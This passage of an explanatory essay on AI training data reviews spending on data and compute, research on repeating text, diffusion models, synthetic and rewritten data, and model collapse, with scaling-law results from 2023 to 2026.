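Nardo had also predicted that AI would improve soonest at tasks with plentiful data. For example, it would improve at elementary mathematics, where a computer can produce endless problems, before high-school biology, where it can't. Reinforcement learning has the same bias, since it works best where a program can check the answer. Nardo was particularly worried that AI might learn to do research on making AI more capable sooner than research on making it safe, because the literature on capabilities is far larger.

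Nardo's prediction that private data collections would give their owners an advantage was less accurate. Nardo expected Facebook, Google and Apple to pull ahead of OpenAI and DeepMind, and thought this might help governments and companies coordinate on safety, because only about a dozen organizations held such collections. But in late 2026, the strongest public models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which had a social network or a search engine in 2022. Public text lasted longer than Nardo had assumed, and developers could buy much of the other data they wanted.

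### What developers pay for data

What AI developers buy has changed along with how they train models. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, describe reinforcement learning environments as central to the leading developers' training. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a software system, with tasks to complete and a program that checks the results. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from November, likewise reports that demand in China has moved from labeled examples to tasks, environments and checking programs. Sellers there quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's actions in an app, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. In the United States, recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys to help train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

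Economists would expect developers to respond to expensive data by using less of it. Nardo showed this with a modified version of the compute-optimal problem, in which the developer has a fixed sum of money to divide between compute and data rather than a fixed amount of compute. When data costs almost nothing, the best balance of model size and data is the one DeepMind found. As each additional token gets more expensive, the best balance shifts toward a larger model and a smaller dataset.

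In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues proposed a related test, comparing how much the leading developers spend on data and on compute. Developers were then spending far more on compute, and the team expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck.

The trend hasn't reversed so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Figures for data are less complete and mostly come from press reports, including PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), and 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), on the data supplier Mercor.

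| Spending | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, compute | $50 billion | 2026, planned | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, compute and infrastructure | nearly $10 billion | third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, reinforcement learning environments | over $1 billion, under discussion | one year from September 2025 | Barber and Denain |
| OpenAI, training data | $500 million, later falling to $200 million | per year, forecast | PC Gamer |
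| Six largest Chinese developers, US data-labeling firms | about $500 million | per year | EconoTimes |
| AI model developers, payments to Mercor | about $560 million | first half of 2026 | 茄子 |

Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, yet in six months all its AI developer customers together paid it about 6 percent of what Anthropic alone spent on compute in three months. Anthropic's 2025 accounts set a looser limit on its total data costs. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $9.7 billion that year, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion covered staff, data and everything else.

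Spending on data is growing quickly from this low base. 茄子 reports that Mercor's revenue rose 70 percent in a year and that the company pays about two-thirds of it to the experts it hires. Most of this money pays for skilled judgment and little of it for bulk text, so the growth is better evidence of the needs of reinforcement learning than of a shortage of web pages.

The comparison also understates spending on data if data includes what models generate. When a model writes its own training text, or attempts a problem a thousand times to learn from the few successes, the cost is counted as compute. A developer short of human text could therefore respond by spending more on chips, and Epoch's test would not detect the shortage.

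Buyers have meanwhile become more careful. Huxiu reports that developers now calculate the return on each purchase, test whether a dataset improves the model, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. Even the best-known datasets are hard to check. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, and an examination found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it covered.

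## Can repeated or machine-written text replace new human text?

The simplest way to stretch a fixed supply of text is to train on it more than once. Before 2023, developers trained most large language models on a single pass through the data, and some researchers advised against repetition. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues cited nostalgebraist's post when they asked what developers should do once the text runs out, then measured how repeating data affects a model's performance.

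The experiments covered over 400 models with between 10 million and about 9 billion parameters, and some models made as many as 1,500 passes over their training text. One comparison used two models with 8.7 billion parameters, each trained on 178 billion tokens. The first model's tokens were all different, while the second was trained on the same 44 billion four times. The second model's loss on new text was only 0.5 percent higher. On 19 language tasks, models with 4.2 billion parameters also did about as well with up to four passes as with one.

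### What another pass is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues turned their results into a formula for effective data, D′, the amount of new text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. The team estimated the constant R\* at 15.4, which means that each repeat is worth about 6 percent less than the one before. D′ then replaces D in DeepMind's equation.

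Four passes include three repeats, so R = 3 and the exponential is 0.823. The repeats are therefore worth 15.4 × (1 − 0.823) = 2.73 datasets, and adding the first pass gives 3.73.

| Passes | Worth in datasets of new text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

Beam's developers made 1.73 passes over their text, and by this formula their 23.8 trillion training tokens were worth only about 1 percent less than the same number of new ones. In Vladimir Nesov's scenario, 20 passes over 100 trillion tokens would produce 2,000 trillion training tokens, worth about 1,200 trillion new ones.

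Muennighoff and colleagues also tried using computer code to make up for a shortage of text. Replacing up to half of the training text with Python did not hurt the models' scores on the language tasks. They suggested that a developer could double a dataset by adding code and then train on it four times, for eight times as many useful tokens. That option is less valuable now, because developers already train on trillions of tokens of code. Beam's developers repeated their code more often than their English web text.

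### When repetition does harm

The formula always levels off as passes are added, but a real model can start to overfit, meaning it memorizes its training text and predicts new text less well. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs, including those with 44 passes, and left most such cases out when they estimated the constants. They argued that a developer can stop training before overfitting begins.

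*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how good a model could get if text were scarce and compute unlimited. The experiments used only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, extra passes over the text eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Much of the problem was that weight decay was set too low. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training, which makes memorizing harder. Developers commonly set it to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times as much. With that change, larger models were consistently better, and the trend suggested a loss of 3.43 for a model of unlimited size.

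Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still. The projected loss for an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models was 3.34, or 3.27 after further tuning. The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the projected result of using both larger models and more of them. No one can reach these limits, but some of the gain is practical. The team trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight others, and it kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging.

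Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the harm from overfitting to the scaling law. They count repeated tokens as if they were new and then add a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is

P × R × N/U

where P is a constant that depends on the training settings. Doubling the number of repeats or the size of the model doubles the penalty, and doubling the unique text halves it. In the more detailed version, each further pass does more damage than the last. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70 percent.

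This reverses part of the 2023 advice. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended spending extra compute mostly on more passes over the data, because their fit showed extra parameters losing value faster than repeated text. Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes once compute is plentiful. They tested this advice with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The model chosen using their law had 2.2 billion parameters and trained for three passes. It reached a loss of about 2.88, compared with 2.96 for the model chosen using the 2023 law, which had 950 million parameters and trained for seven passes.

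Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in Muennighoff and colleagues' basic equation. Muennighoff's team had fitted it to points from DeepMind's training runs instead of their own, and it described their single-pass runs poorly. When Lovelace's team refitted the equation, the rapid loss of value from extra parameters almost disappeared. As with the 2024 correction to DeepMind's law, the experimental results proved more reliable than the equation.

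The most a developer can gain from repeating text also seems to fall as models grow and as the number of unique tokens per parameter rises. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) found this in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, where they trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, their fitted formula implies that repeats are worth at most about four extra datasets of new text for a model with 600 million parameters. When the formula is extrapolated to 7 billion parameters, the limit falls to about one and a half. The 2023 formula gives 15.4 for both model sizes.

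The estimate for 7 billion parameters is far outside the range Qin and colleagues tested. The 2023 comparison shows that four passes can work well for a model with 8.7 billion parameters, but that model had only about five unique tokens per parameter. Overtrained models have far more, so repetition may help them less than the table indicates.

Two other groups also found that the older laws fit repeated data badly. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) used an equation with an overfitting term, which predicted held-out results better than earlier equations in 16 of 18 tests. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that extra unique text helps large models more than small ones, as did Videau and colleagues. Researchers have not yet agreed on a replacement for the 2023 formula, but the newer papers all find that how much repetition hurts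 performance depends on model size and training settings.

### Do diffusion models learn more from the same text?

An ordinary language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, using the text on both sides. Each pass over the text hides different tokens, so the same sentence gives the model a new prediction task.

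*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared diffusion models with ordinary ones at 1 billion parameters, using 96 billion training tokens drawn from between 0.5 billion and 96 billion unique ones. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens performed about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion. In a larger test, models of both types with 1.7 billion parameters made about 150 passes through 10 billion tokens of Python, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on coding benchmarks. Ordinary models still did better when unique text was plentiful. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found that diffusion models outperform ordinary ones once there is enough compute for many passes.

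Both studies used the standard weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found far too low for repeated text. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with both the standard weight decay and a higher one, training models with 257 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens.

| Model type | Loss, standard weight decay | Loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
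| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model no longer has an advantage in the second column. Its reported loss is an upper bound, so the two models may be equally good. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. It attributed most of the benefit to randomly hiding tokens and found that ordinary models could match that benefit with suitable settings.

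Hiding tokens seems to help a little in its own right. When Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models with strong weight decay on both complete and partly hidden text, the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. That is far less than the threefold advantage in the original comparison, but it doesn't require a new type of model.

### Where synthetic data gets its information

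Synthetic data is text that a model has written or rewritten. How much a model can learn from it depends on where the information in it comes from, even though the supply can look unlimited.

When a model writes a textbook chapter from a short prompt, nearly all the content comes from its training. This can help a weaker model learn from a stronger one, but a company building the strongest model can't rely on this benefit because it has no better model to generate the text. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which a 123-billion-parameter model generated mathematics text for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Even with this much larger writer, the gains leveled off at about 300 billion tokens.

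When a model rephrases a web page, the facts can come from the page while the model changes the form, for example by turning a rambling article into a list of questions and answers. The model may also add knowledge or mistakes of its own. Rephrasing could be especially useful for poorly written pages. Epoch AI assumed that developers can use only 10 to 40 percent of web text, so making some of the rest usable would add human information that developers would otherwise leave out of training.

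For problems with checkable answers, testing a model's output can also add information that the model lacked. For example, a model can write a hundred programs, and running them shows which ones work. This approach comes closest to ESRogs's 2022 prediction of generated and filtered data. Like reinforcement learning, it suits programming and mathematics much better than history or fiction.

### Model collapse

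The best-known argument against synthetic data comes from Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023. They trained models on the output of earlier models and found that quality declined over generations. Any finite sample of a model's writing will leave out some rare words and facts. The next model can't learn them from that sample, and its own output will leave out more. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) describes this decline as inevitable when each model learns only from synthetic data.

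Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't normally throw away their human text. In their version, each generation trains on the original data plus everything that earlier models have produced. They worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, a simple statistical model. Suppose a model trained on the original data has an error of 1. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n. If the data accumulates, the error is

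1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 with replacement and 1.55 with accumulation. Errors stay small in the second case because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total.

This is a good answer to the claim that synthetic data must ruin later models. But the error in this example still ends up higher than with the original data alone, so it doesn't show that synthetic data helps. The example has no step for rejecting bad output, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering for future work. Companies select what they train on, so neither result closely describes what they do.

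### How much does rewriting help?

BeyondWeb, a 2025 project from the company DatologyAI, tested rewritten web pages at trillion-token scale. According to Roberts and colleagues, it found that rewriting kept helping as training grew, but that rewriters larger than about 3 billion parameters gave no further benefit. A rewriter's benchmark scores also poorly predicted the value of its text. These results suggest that much of the value comes from the original pages and their new form, not from the rewriter's own knowledge.

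In an October 2026 study, Roberts and colleagues examined how much of a training set should be rewritten text. They added two terms to DeepMind's equation, one for the share of rewritten text and one for the harm from repeating human text. They also counted the compute needed for rewriting, which earlier scaling studies of synthetic data had left out.

In their first experiments, human text was plentiful. A model with 1.7 billion parameters had rewritten web pages as mathematics lessons, tables, tutorials or lists of questions and answers. The team trained small models with eleven shares of rewritten text, from none to all, and used the results to predict the best mixture for a much larger run. For general text, the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10 percent at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32 percent at 10²² FLOP, where it leveled off. For questions and answers, the projected limit was 77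 percent. For mathematics and code, the best training set eventually contained only rewrites.

To test the prediction, the team trained models with 22 billion parameters on four mixtures. The 32 percent mixture did best on general text, with a loss of 0.983 bits per byte (lower is better), within 1.1 percent of the prediction. The loss was 1.061 for human text alone and 0.972 for the rewriter. The new model still beat the rewriter on 10 of 16 kinds of text with about a tenth of the training compute, so a rewriter's ability does not strictly limit a model trained on its output.

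Some of the improvement came from the rewriting model's training data, which included mathematics and code that were missing from the web pages. One collection of code accounts for a third of the average gain over human text, while on Wikipedia articles the score improved only from 0.726 to 0.716. A leading company has already trained on good code, so it should expect a smaller gain.

The second set of experiments is closer to the problem the post raised. The team had only 5 billion tokens of human text and trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model's rewriter was the same size and was trained on the same text, with brief additional training in rewriting based on 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. Models trained only on the human text began to overfit after about three passes. At every model size, adding rewrites gave a lower loss than the best run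 without them. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 percent with compute for three passes to 71 percent with compute for 24 passes.

The rewriter had almost no outside information to add, so the gain probably came from variety. A model that sees a fact in several forms is less likely to memorize one exact wording. Rewriting would then work partly like strong weight decay or hidden tokens, by helping a model learn more from the same text, but it would not supply facts that the original text lacks.

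Qin and colleagues, who also tested paraphrases, are more pessimistic about larger models. Their fitted law suggests that paraphrases stop helping at about 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues cite their result with a 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against this, but that model was trained on plenty of human text, and the rewriter had outside knowledge. The result shows that rewriting can help a large model, but not that a large model can keep gaining from paraphrases of a small, fixed collection. Rewriting also helped less when Roberts and colleagues used a different web dataset, so the benefit depends on the source text.

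### How large were the experiments?

Of these, BeyondWeb's runs are the closest to commercial training, at least in the amount of text. The largest comparisons of repetition, diffusion and rewriting all used roughly 10²² FLOP, about 1/50,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Roberts and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter models were trained on only about 75 billion tokens each, or between three and four per parameter. The evidence for strong weight decay and for averaging several models comes from even smaller experiments, mostly using models with under 2 billion parameters and a few hundred million unique tokens. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm their law at the scale of the largest models.

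Developers already use some of these methods in much larger training runs. Beam's developers repeated much of its training text, and Arcee AI generated much of the text used to train Trinity Large. But these examples don't show how much new human text the methods replaced, because measuring that would require a second model of the same size trained on more human text.

The experiments are already at a realistic scale for smaller languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that after filtering, one web collection has about 100 million tokens left in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. Arkios's developers found 4.18 billion tokens of public Nepali, close to the 5 billion tokens that Roberts and colleagues used. Developers in these languages can apply the results with little extrapolation, although they would need a rewriter that writes the language well.
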